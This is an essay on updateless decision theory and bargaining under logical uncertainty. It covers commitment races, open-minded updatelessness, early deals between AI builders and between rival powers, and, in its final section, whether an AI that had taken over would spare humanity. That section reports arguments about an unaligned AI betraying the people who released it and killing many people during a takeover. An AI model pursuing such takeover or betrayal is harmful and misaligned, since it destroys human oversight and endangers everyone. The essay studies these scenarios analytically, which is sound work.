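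An agent that knew exactly what was coming would face no conflict. Suppose it knows that the trillionth digit of pi will be useful only because a quiz-show host will ask for it. The agent can plan to calculate the digit for the host and ignore it everywhere else. Agents rarely know this much about their future. Learning everything first and then deciding which information to use doesn't help, because that decision will depend on what the agent has learned.

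Yudkowsky replied to this argument by saying that an updateless agent never has to stay ignorant. Information can hurt such an agent, he said, only if somebody punishes it for knowing, and anyone who does that will usually lose something too. Soto agreed that updateless agents are free to learn, and admitted to having caricatured them. But these agents still have to decide in advance which of their actions will depend on what they learn, and agents with different priors will decide this differently. If two agents each expect the other to give way, both may plan never to give way themselves.

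Soto also argues that very intelligent agents won't necessarily find a solution that people can't. One could reasonably expect them to succeed at a task of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go, but Soto thinks bargaining is more like playing Go against a copy of yourself, because the opponent improves as fast as you do. The comparison is imperfect, since Go always has a loser, whereas cleverer bargainers may also get better at finding deals that suit both sides. Soto accepts this possibility but sees no guarantee that this skill will improve faster than their skill at exploiting each other.

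### Why agents would hurry

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that some agents will want to make commitments as soon as possible, and that the results can be disastrous. These agents consider only the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how the present situation came about. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will themselves give in to credible threats. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it before either notices the other doing it, they crash.

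In *The Commitment Races problem*, which agent commits first depends on how much each has learned about the other's commitments when it makes its own, not on clock time. An agent can therefore lose the race just by thinking. In a game of Chicken, an agent that works out that the other driver has probably committed to not swerving will want to swerve, so it may prefer to commit before it reaches that conclusion. Both agents would do better if both thought for longer, but each gains by committing slightly sooner than the other.

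A commenter on Soto's post doubted that there could be a race, because an agent that calculates its decision is only discovering what it was always going to do. Soto replied that neither agent knows the answer until it has finished calculating. Either can cut the calculation short if it expects the other to take this into account.

Becoming updateless is an extreme case because it means making a great many commitments at once. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and was later glad that people can't really bind themselves like that.

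Kokotajlo argues that a clever agent may still be bound by bad commitments, because the pressure to commit begins before the agent has become clever. That seems right, but the strength of the pressure depends on whether other agents can see or predict the commitment. In a game of chicken, a driver gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel if the other driver can neither see it nor predict it.

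The two maximizers could have a race of this kind before they know the digit, because both would prefer a wide range of unequal deals to no deal. Suppose the paperclip maximizer binds itself to terms that favour it: it hands over control only 1% of the time when it wins, while the staples maximizer always hands over control when it wins. The staples maximizer should still accept. But if each binds itself to terms that favour itself before learning what the other has done, they will make no deal.

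With Dai's figures, a strict maximizer has little reason to race for better terms. They would add only about 5 × 10^9 paperclips to the 5 × 10^19 it would get from an even exchange, so the risk is worthwhile only if the chance of a clash is below about one in ten billion. The incentive is much stronger with logarithmic utility. The paperclip maximizer can then insist on handing over control only slightly more than half the time, which is worth almost 12.5 units if the other side accepts, compared with 10 for an even exchange and 5 for no deal. It therefore gains by racing if the chance of a clash is below about one third.

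### An opponent Alice had not thought of

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin illustrate their proposal for revising a prior with a version of Chicken in which Alice's opponent moves first and can perfectly predict her response. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the opponent swerves, −1 if she swerves and the opponent dares, and −10 if they crash.

A normal opponent does whatever is best given Alice's policy. This opponent swerves if Alice will dare whatever happens, and dares if she would swerve on seeing the opponent dare. A crazy opponent always dares. Let p be the probability that the opponent is crazy.

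| Alice's policy | Against a normal opponent | Against a crazy opponent | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Swerve if the opponent dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Alice should always dare if p is below 10%, and should be ready to swerve if it is above. Always daring is worth −0.5 when p is 5% and −5 when p is 50%.

Even below 1/10, being updateless can hurt Alice. If she always dares, normal opponents swerve, so an opponent who dares must be crazy. When she faces one, an updateless Alice knows that she will crash if she dares, but she dares anyway. She accepts this loss for the same reason that she would pay Omega.

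Now suppose Alice has never considered that an opponent might be crazy. She commits to always daring and expects every opponent to swerve. Then she sees her opponent dare, which she had thought couldn't happen, and realizes the opponent may be crazy.

A closed-minded Alice ignores the new idea and keeps to her plan. This is consistent, but unwise if her prior left out something important. She may even be unable to keep to the plan, because she might discover a rule that forbids the action she had planned.

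An open-minded Alice asks what probability she should have given to crazy opponents at the start, if she had thought of them. She then follows the policy that looks best under this revised prior. She swerves if she decides the two types should have been equally likely, but still dares if she settles on a 5% chance of a crazy opponent.

Alice uses the new idea to correct the prior from which she judges her whole policy. In ordinary updating, she would instead use the fact that her opponent dared as evidence of how likely this particular opponent is to be crazy.

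### Why Alice can't always be both optimal and safe

A normal opponent can exploit an open-minded Alice. If he foresees that she will swerve once she thinks of crazy opponents, he dares so that she will think of them. She then gets −1, whereas he would have swerved against a closed-minded Alice, who would have got 0.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin therefore define another kind of open-minded agent, which revises its policy only if doing so wouldn't let an opponent exploit it in this way. The table compares the three, assuming that Alice now thinks she should have considered the two types equally likely.

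| Kind of agent | Against a normal opponent | Against a crazy opponent | Expected value by the revised prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Open-minded, choosing the best policy by the revised prior | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Open-minded unless this would let others exploit it | 0 | −10 | −5 |

When an opponent dares, Alice can't see which type he is, so she has to treat both types alike. No policy can both avoid exploitation, which requires her to dare, and do what is best by her revised prior, which requires her to swerve.

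Macé, Clifton and Kollin prefer the agent that does best according to its revised prior. In this game they seem to be right, because Alice isn't worse off for having thought of crazy opponents late. If she had known from the start that half of all opponents were crazy, she would have planned to swerve, and normal opponents would have taken advantage of that too.

In the discussion of their proposal, Kokotajlo objected that it doesn't end commitment races, because agents can still race to influence what others think about. A co-author replied that this incentive only encourages others to tell Alice things she would have wanted to know from the start.

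This reply works if Alice chooses the new probability well. Suppose only one opponent in a thousand is crazy, so that she would lose 0.01 on average by always daring. If a normal opponent's bluff makes her think that half of all opponents are crazy, she swerves and loses 1.

There is no agreed way to choose the number. According to a popular rule called reverse Bayesianism, thinking of a new possibility shouldn't change the relative probabilities of the old ones. The rule doesn't help Alice, who had only one type of opponent in mind before, and philosophers have found cases where it fails. She could treat the types as equally likely, or ask what sort of evolution might have produced her opponents and how often it would produce crazy ones. These two methods could easily give numbers on opposite sides of 1/10.

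An open-minded agent may also want to become closed-minded. For example, if opponents find a fixed policy easier to predict, adopting one may make them more likely to swerve. Open-mindedness therefore doesn't guarantee reflective consistency.

### Demands that don't fit together

Two agents can clash even after both have thought of every possibility. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) argues that open-mindedness prevents commitments made in ignorance of some option, but doesn't give agents the same prior. If each refuses to let its demand depend on the other's, they are in effect choosing at the same time.

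Suppose two drivers have Alice's payoffs, except that they choose simultaneously and each gets −0.5 if both swerve. A driver who thinks that the other will dare with probability q should dare if

−10q > −q − 0.5(1−q),

which means that q is below 1/19, or about 5%. If each driver puts q at 4%, both dare and they crash. Each has made the best choice according to a prior that was badly wrong about the other.

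Agents can clash like this even if they want to be fair. *The Commitment Races problem* gives the example of two AIs that each commit to punishing anyone who demands too much. One judges demands by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

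These can conflict. Suppose two agents are dividing a resource and get nothing if they disagree. The first agent's utility equals its share, and the second's equals the square root of its share. The Nash solution gives the first agent 66.7%, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it 61.8%. If the first agent insists on the Nash solution and the second on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, they demand 66.7% and 38.2%, which add up to 104.9%, so neither gets anything.

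The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent conflict between AIs, describes a similar problem in an April 2026 research agenda. Two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, and each finds out too late that the other has done the same. Each AI could add a clause that withdraws its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. But a rival that knew about the clause could make a high demand and wait for the clause to take effect. This is Soto's trade-off again, since the clause prevents conflict by letting the other side's behaviour decide the outcome.

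Another suggestion is to reject unfair demands often enough that making them brings no benefit. In the simultaneous game, the drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each an average of −0.5. If one insists on daring instead, the other can dare back slightly more than 5% of the time, which brings the bully's average below −0.5. The 2023 essay points out that this deters only a bully who takes the other driver's policy into account. The retaliating driver has refused to let a bully's commitments influence its policy, and the bully may likewise have refused to let the threat of retaliation influence its own.

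The Center on Long-Term Risk is working on what it calls safe Pareto improvements, which are changes that would make conflict less harmful without altering anyone's demands. Suppose the drivers fit bumpers that reduce the harm from a crash from 10 to 3. The bumpers alone would encourage recklessness, because daring would become worthwhile whenever q was below 20%. The drivers would also have to commit to choosing as if the harm were still 10. They would then crash no more often than before, each crash would be less harmful, and they wouldn't have to agree on what was fair. Researchers are still working out when each side would accept such an arrangement.

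### What open-mindedness would mean for a deal about a digit

*Open-minded updatelessness* does not cover logical uncertainty, but one can still ask what its proposal would mean for two maximizers that agreed to the exchange before they knew the digit.

Learning that the digit is odd wouldn't give the paperclip maximizer a reason to revise its prior, because it had already considered that possibility. If it is updateless about the digit, it should hand over control whether it is open-minded or closed-minded.

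It might have a reason to revise if it discovered something about the deal that it had overlooked. For example, it might realize that Omega could have deliberately picked a digit it knew to be odd. Suppose the paperclip maximizer decides that it should have given this an even chance, and otherwise treated the digit as a fair coin. The probability of an odd digit should then have been

½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 75%.

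A strict maximizer would still have wanted the exchange at those odds, so it hands over control. With logarithmic utility, the exchange is worth making only if the probability is below two thirds, so an open-minded paperclip maximizer keeps control, while a closed-minded one hands it over.

Alternatively, the paperclip maximizer might never have considered that the staples maximizer could break its promise if the digit were even. The paperclip maximizer should then keep control if the revised prior makes cheating so likely that the exchange would not have been worthwhile.

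The loser could abuse this, because it has an incentive to search for overlooked possibilities that would excuse it once the digit is known. Its revised prior is supposed to be the one it should have had before it knew who would lose, but the other side cannot easily check this. People who write real contracts can at least list in advance the surprises that will release them.

The proposal is hardest to apply to an agent that first considers the digit when it learns the answer, as Dai's paperclip maximizer does. One of the authors discussed a case like this in a reply to Kokotajlo. The agent would have to work out what probability it would have given the statement if it had considered it from the start, and then act as it would have committed itself to act. The author conceded that nobody knows how to do this, but considered it a problem for any theory that uses logical priors. If the probability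 is one half, the paperclip maximizer should hand over control, but if it should have been certain, it should keep control.

Kokotajlo suspected that the race to commit would continue even if agents judged their commitments as if they had seen nothing. They would still have to work out the mathematics and game theory gradually, so they could gain by committing before they had reasoned very far.

### Paying every week for one toss

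An agent allowed to revise its prior may eventually stop keeping a deal that it was right to keep at first. Demski's example, in which Omega asks for $100 every week over the same coin toss, is meant to make stopping seem reasonable. An updateless agent that values each dollar equally has no reason to stop, because the policy of paying is worth $4,950 for every week it covers.

Several readers were unmoved. One pointed out that the case is equivalent to a single request for a recurring payment, so the repetition shouldn't change anything. Demski later accepted that the example only persuades people who already share the intuition.

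*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* also gives a more precise version of the idea of eventually using a fact. In week t, the agent judges its policy using the beliefs it had in week f(t), where f(t) increases without limit but possibly very slowly. Suppose Omega first asks in week 10, when the agent learns how the coin landed. If f(t) is half of t, the agent stops paying in week 20, after 10 payments totalling $1,000. If f(t) is the base-2 logarithm of t, it stops in week 1,024, after 1,014 payments totalling $101,400. A partner who knew the rule but not f couldn't tell how long a deal would last.

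Demski also considers a bargain between the versions of you who see each result of the toss. Suppose you have $500 and Omega will ask you for payment five times. You choose the number of payments that maximizes the product of your final wealth in the two cases.

| Number of payments | Wealth if the toss went your way | Wealth if it went against you | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
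| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

If both sides would be left with nothing if they failed to agree, the best plan is to pay twice and then refuse. But if each would instead keep its $500, paying could only leave the side that lost the toss worse off, so it wouldn't agree to pay even once.

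Demski's more persuasive argument is about uncertainty over which prior is right. Someone building an updateless AI to use humanity's prior might have narrowed that prior down to two candidates. They would want the AI to find out which is correct, if it can, and use that one, especially if acting on an average of the two would be disastrous. Demski thinks people are in the same position, because they are still working out which prior they ought to use.

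Soto replied that somebody could exploit this kind of learning too, and that nobody can tell in advance which updates are safe. Paying Omega sometimes and refusing at other times doesn't avoid the trade-off, because the agent still gives up one benefit for the other each time. Demski was content with that, because an agent could gain something from being updateless without sacrificing too much in any one world.

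Demski's 2025 proposal in *Geometric UDT*, which treats hypotheses as parties bargaining from a fallback, has trouble with very broad priors. If two hypotheses have exactly opposite values, any gain for one is a loss for the other. At least one of them then gains nothing from any acceptable deal, so the product of all the hypotheses' gains, which the method uses to rank deals, is zero. The method therefore can't rank even a deal that helps every other hypothesis above the fallback. If every hypothesis has an opposite, no deal can help one without harming another. Demski suggests that a deal might only need to suit a large enough coalition of hypotheses, but doesn't say how to choose the coalition.

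A later review of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* agrees that an agent can't both learn and remain perfectly updateless. The reviewer wants agents to stay updateless about physical events but learn about logic, which is close to the rule of using everything one computes. The reviewer expects a formal theory of such agents to imply something like Demski's rule, but hasn't yet proved that it does.

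## Whether negotiators should fix terms early or wait

In Dai's more realistic case, two people building an AI together don't yet know how capable it will be or how efficiently it will serve each of them. *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* describes three options. They can agree now on how much weight the AI should give each person's utility function. They can give it both utility functions and let it set the weights later, using a formal bargaining rule, when it knows more. Or they can follow the staples maximizer's reasoning and bargain as if they knew even less than they do.

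### A worked example

The builders, A and B, think two states are equally likely. In state 1, the AI can produce 100 units of what A wants or 10 units of what B wants. In state 2, it can produce 10 units for A or 100 for B. It can also divide its effort, so an even split in state 1 yields 50 units for A and 5 for B.

If the builders agree now on equal weights, the AI will maximize the sum of their units. It will work only for A in state 1 and only for B in state 2, so each builder expects ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50 units.

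Negotiators who wait need a bargaining rule, such as the Nash solution, which picks the outcome with the largest product of the two sides' gains. Anbarci, Rong and Roy describe the problem John Nash studied in 1950 as consisting of a feasible set (every pair of utilities the parties could reach together) and a disagreement point (the utilities they get if they don't agree). Gains are measured from the disagreement point. Nash showed that only the pair of utilities this rule picks satisfies a list of desirable properties.

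Assume that if the builders can't agree, nobody builds the AI and both get nothing. If the AI gives a share x of its effort to A in state 1, the product of the builders' gains is 100x × 10(1−x), which is largest when x is one half. A then gets 50 units and B gets 5. In state 2 the numbers are reversed, so each builder expects ½ × 50 + ½ × 5 = 27.5 units.

The table also includes an egalitarian rule, under which the AI learns the state and then gives both builders the same number of units.

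| | Units in state 1 (A, B) | Units in state 2 (A, B) | Expected units for each at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, fixed now | 100, 0 | 0, 100 | 50 |
| Nash bargaining, after the state is known | 50, 5 | 5, 50 | 27.5 |
| Equal units, after the state is known | 9.1, 9.1 | 9.1, 9.1 | 9.1 |

By waiting, each builder loses almost half of what they could expect, and they lose more the more the later rule is designed to even things out. Fixing the weights early settles only how much each builder counts, so the AI still learns which state it is in and acts accordingly.

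Dai worried that weights chosen now will probably look wrong once the AI knows the relevant facts. In state 1, equal weights leave B with nothing, but B accepted that risk in return for 100 units in state 2. A more serious problem is that "equal weights" has no meaning until the builders agree on units. If A counted in units a twentieth of the size, the AI could produce 200 of them in state 2, compared with 100 for B, and it would work for A in both states. Nash bargaining avoids this because changing A's units multiplies every product by the same number, so the best division stays the same.

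### When one builder would rather wait

Let p be the probability of state 1. B expects 100(1−p) units from equal weights and 5p + 50(1−p) from waiting, so B prefers to wait if p is above 10/11, or about 91%. A prefers to wait if p is below 1/11.

This gives B a reason to reject equal weights, but not every early deal. At p = 95%, equal weights give B 5 units on average and waiting gives B 7.25. Suppose the builders agree instead that the AI will work only for B in state 2 and will spend 30% of its effort on B in state 1. B then expects 7.85 units, and A expects 66.5, compared with 47.75 from waiting. As long as both states are possible, the builders can find early terms that give both of them more on average than waiting would.

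Bargaining as if they knew less is harder to justify. If they pretend the odds are even when they think state 1 is 95% likely, they will settle on equal weights, and B will give up 2.25 units compared with waiting. If they already know they are in state 1, B gives up the 5 units that Nash bargaining would have provided and gets nothing in return. B can also refuse to help build the AI, whereas the staples maximizer had nothing to withhold. So B has no reason to accept the pretence unless B already thinks people should honour deals they would have made in ignorance.

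One of Dai's readers applied the problem to a single person with conflicting desires. Ordinarily the conflicting selves should merge into one agent with a weighted average of their aims, but the reader thought they should perhaps stay separate until the person knows more logical facts. Another reader called waiting the safe default, because you shouldn't throw away information before you know whether it matters, provided keeping it requires little sacrifice. The case of the two builders shows that keeping the question open sometimes requires a larger one.

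Even builders who agree to use Nash's rule may disagree about when to apply it. Suppose builders A and B face two equally likely states. In one, the AI can divide 100 units between them however they like. In the other, it can give A 60 units and B 20, with no trade-off between them. If they wait, they will split the 100 equally, so A expects 55 units and B expects 35. If they apply Nash's rule now to their expected units, B gets 70 of the 100 and each expects 45, so A would rather wait.

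Perles and Maschler (1981), in *The super-additive solution for the Nash bargaining game*, developed a different rule for this reason. People who follow it always prefer agreeing immediately to waiting for the set of possible outcomes to change. Maximizing a fixed weighted sum of utilities also avoids the problem. According to Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, an efficient rule that meets a linearity condition must be utilitarian, meaning it maximizes a weighted sum of utilities. Roughly, the condition is that the rule gives the same result whether people apply it before or after the uncertainty is resolved.

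People don't seem to judge fairness by a rule of this kind. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which people allocated lottery tickets. Most commonly, they chose the allocation that was fair before the draw, then switched to the one that was fair afterwards once they learned the colour of the winning ticket. If one person holds the red tickets and another the blue ones, each has an even chance. But if the allocator learns that a blue ticket has won and then shares out the blue tickets equally, the holder of the red tickets had a 75% chance all along. If the two builders expect to revise the weights similarly once they see who has lost, they are back to about 27.5 units each.

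### Builders who disagree about the odds

So far A and B have had the same beliefs. If each is 90% sure of the state that suits them, the early deal looks even better, because each expects 90 units from equal weights and only 45.5 from waiting.

Critch and Russell's *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) works out what a shared machine should do for people who disagree like this. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green, though neither cares about the colour. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

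No robot with fixed weights can carry out this plan reliably. If Alice's share of the weight is below one third, the robot gives Bob the whole cake whatever its colour. Between one third and two thirds it cuts the cake in half, and above two thirds it gives everything to Alice. Critch and Russell proved that an arrangement that can't be improved for one person without hurting the other must instead choose the action that maximizes

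w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁(utility₁) + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂(utility₂).

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights. P₁ is the probability that the first person's beliefs gave to what the robot has since observed, and E₁ is that person's expected utility, calculated from their own updated beliefs. P₂ and E₂ are the same for the second person. With equal starting weights, a red cake leaves Alice with nine times as much weight as Bob, so she gets all of it. (Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, had derived the same rule for two players who build one machine.)

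If both people have the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed, and the rule reduces to the fixed weighted sum that the economist John Harsanyi recommended. If they disagree, the weights can shift dramatically. After three observations that Alice's beliefs each predicted nine times better than Bob's, she would have 729 times his weight. Bob would then have good reason to want a new agreement, and Critch and Russell acknowledge that the arrangement works only if people still uphold the contract after its implicit bets are settled. They also assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In a real negotiation, Bob might take Alice's confidence as a sign that she knows something about the cake.

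### Two powers in a race that one will win

Critch wanted to help countries share a powerful AI instead of racing to build rival ones. Forethought models a similar choice in its March 2026 essay on early agreements. In the model, the United States and China both expect that one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take nearly all future resources. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each country's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so winning is worth 4 and losing is worth 0.

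If the United States wins with probability p, its expected utility without a deal is 4p, which is what it would get from a guaranteed 10^(4p) units. China's equivalent is 10^(4(1−p)). Each side will accept anything above its own figure. The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after both sides have received these minimum amounts:

surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1−p)).

| Chance that the United States wins | Least it would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus as a share of all resources |
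|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 98.0% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60.2% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 36.9% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 8.8% |

At even odds, both sides would much prefer a guaranteed 5,000 units to the race, which is worth only 100 units to each. Both would accept an equal split as long as p, the United States' chance of winning, is between about 8% and 92%. At 99%, a deal is still possible, but the United States would insist on at least 91% of the total.

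Forethought also shows that the surplus can be expected to shrink from any starting point, even if one side is already far ahead. This is because a move towards even odds adds less to the surplus than an equal move away from them subtracts. Today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities the two sides might hold tomorrow, or they would already have changed their minds. Suppose p is 90% and news will move it to 85% or 95% with equal probability. The surplus is 60.2% now and will become either 74.8% or 36.9%, an average of 55.9%.

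If the two sides always split the surplus equally, the side that is behind would want to sign early and the leader would have reason to wait. But the side that is behind can offer the leader a larger share for signing now, which leaves both better off than if they waited.

A late deal still divides all 10,000 units, even if the surplus is smaller. How much the powers lose by delaying depends on how long they wait. Suppose they start at even odds, wait until one of them has a 90% chance of winning, and then divide the surplus equally. The leader gets about 6,990 units and the other about 3,010. Before they know who will lead, that gamble is worth the same to each as a guaranteed 4,590 units, about 8% less than the 5,000 they could have had. If they wait until one side has won, each faces a gamble worth only 100 units. On these assumptions, the powers can take some time to think but should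 agree before the result is known.

### A deal about an unproved conjecture

One of Forethought's examples closely resembles a logical coin. Ava's mathematical research depends on an unproved conjecture being true, and Ben's depends on it being false. They agree that if someone settles the question, the one whose work is vindicated will pay the other, with a trusted friend as arbiter. The deal insures each of them against having spent years on research that rests on a false assumption.

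Ava and Ben can see that this is sensible without a theory of impossible worlds. Each has real doubts about the conjecture when they sign, and each makes the other a promise that holds whether or not it is true. If they had never discussed a deal, and Ben asked Ava for money after somebody proved the conjecture, he would have only a hypothetical contract, like the buyer in Dworkin's painting example. Forethought's argument doesn't help him, because the deals it describes benefit only people who make them before the answer is known.

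A signature may also not be enough to make a deal hold. Private parties can use a court or an arbiter, and the two builders can rely on the AI they have programmed, but a great power that could take everything by breaking its word has no authority above it. Forethought suggests that rivals could grow at the same pace, so that neither could ever win by a single betrayal and each could punish small violations. They could also hand enforcement to AI systems that would act against their own makers, or build a joint force to police the treaty. All of these measures require each side to see what the other is doing, and the decisive technology may be easy to hide. Short agreements with planned renegotiation carry less risk, but each side has reason to race for a stronger position as the expiry date approaches.

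### The danger of signing too early

The case for early deals assumes that the parties know what they want. Forethought's main worry is that people would make enormous decisions before they were wise enough. Someone who makes a bet may later regret losing it, or may realise that it was foolish even given what they knew at the time. A person might sell a claim to future resources because they can't imagine a use for more wealth, and later think of many. For similar reasons, societies already stop children from taking on debt or signing long employment contracts.

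Some people will also understand the deals much better than others. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth. Such a mistake would be even harder to repair if people could no longer earn wealth back by working.

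Forethought proposes several safeguards:

- Only people who can show that they understand a deal may enter it.
- A court, or an AI model that the parties choose in advance, may cancel a deal that was clearly unwise when they signed it.
- Nobody may stake more than a fixed part of their future resources, such as 10%.
- Whoever gains resources through a deal may not use them for weapons or serious harm.

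The power to cancel is the hardest of these to design, because the losing party will look for evidence that the deal was a mistake from the start. A cap is simpler but limits the benefit. If the two builders put 10% of the AI's effort under equal weights and bargain over the rest later, each expects 29.75 units, only slightly more than the 27.5 from waiting. In return, the unlucky builder gets 4.5 units instead of none.

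Forethought leans towards allowing the most promising deals gradually, and is most enthusiastic about power-sharing between states. That seems reasonable. Once the parties learn who will win, they lose the chance to trade, so it makes sense to agree on shares before then but leave the use of those shares open for as long as possible, since people choose better as they learn more about what is worth wanting. Deals that depend on moral questions are difficult because the same discovery may determine who wins the bet and show that the bet was a bad idea.

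### Whether an AI that had won would share

Some people hope this kind of reasoning would protect humanity from an AI that had taken control and didn't share human aims. Before anyone knew who would win, both sides might have wanted a deal in which the winner leaves the loser something. If the AI follows an updateless decision theory, it might honour that deal and spare the Earth.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that decision theory gives no such assurance. An agent of this kind cooperates to get more of what it wants, not out of friendliness, and this works only if someone else's behaviour depends on what it does. Suppose people release an AI because they guess there is an even chance it will give them half the universe. An AI that plans to betray them looks the same to them, so they release it too, and it ends up with twice as many paperclips as one that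 shares. Unless people can tell the two apart, the AI gains nothing by sharing.

Matolcsi (2024) offers the strongest reply in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. If humanity builds an AI that shares its aims, and later settles much of the universe, humanity could run convincing simulations of societies on the verge of building AI. Whenever an AI took over in a simulation but left the simulated people free on their Earth, the humans outside would give it ten real planets. If the AI didn't leave them free, the humans outside would stop it but let it go on existing on a server.

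An AI that takes over in reality can't rule out that it is in one of these simulations. If it spares humanity, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is simulated, so an AI that wants as many planets as possible should spare people if it puts the chance of being simulated above 1 in 11. The approved behaviour includes binding itself before it becomes clever enough to tell whether it is simulated. It therefore decides while it is actually ignorant, and nobody has to persuade it afterwards to honour an imaginary deal.

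This proposal answers several of Soares's objections. The simulators can watch what the AI does, so the reward depends on its behaviour. They ask for one planet, not half the universe, and they don't threaten to torture an AI that refuses. In the discussion, Soares and others replied that the simulations add nothing if the AI cares about the whole of reality. The deal then depends on how likely humans were to win and how much they would offer. If humans had a 1% chance, they would have to offer a little over 99 planets for each one spared, which a civilization with billions of planets could easily give up.

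Soares doubted that the chance was large enough. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch. A person might give humanity a 50% chance only because they don't know whether the facts of computer science make AI easy or hard to control. If those facts are unfavourable, humans may lose in almost every branch. Soares calculated that if victory required 75 lucky coin tosses, the winners couldn't spend everything they had and buy even one star for the losers.

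The difference between a coin and a digit of pi matters here too. If humans win in some branches, real people there can give the AI something in return for sharing. If the outcome depends only on a mathematical fact about how hard the problem is, the people who would have done so exist only in an impossible world. An AI that had worked out the fact would then share only if it were updateless about logic.

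Matolcsi replied that history is too chaotic for the odds to be so extreme, and that the payers need only come from a civilization similar to ours, which could have separated from our history long ago. Soares agreed that a difference of 75 coin tosses fifty years ago would very likely be enough, since it could change who was born. But he thought such distant winners would have very many doomed civilizations to rescue. While they were negotiating a bet, Soares conceded that an AI should accept the offer if it can't distinguish its situation from a convincing simulation. He still thought the argument amounted to aliens buying humans from the AI, and expected the result to be strange rather than pleasant.

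Even if the argument works, it gives humanity little assurance. Matolcsi warns that an AI might still kill a great many people while taking over, because a few planets matter less to it than improving its chance of winning the universe. Another participant pointed out that such trades only multiply whatever chance humanity already has, since whatever humans give in exchange has to come from worlds where they won.

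The humans in those worlds would also have to want to honour the deal. Like the paperclip maximizer, they would be asked to keep a deal they never made and could no longer benefit from. Matolcsi feared that people who had survived would see no reason to give up ten planets for one, and hoped to commit them in advance. Dai answered that nothing we do today could bind them, just as an adult feels free to ignore a childhood vow to spend all their money on comic books. An AI that thought they were only 50% likely to honour the deal would need the probability of being simulated to be above 1 in 6 for the deal to be worthwhile.
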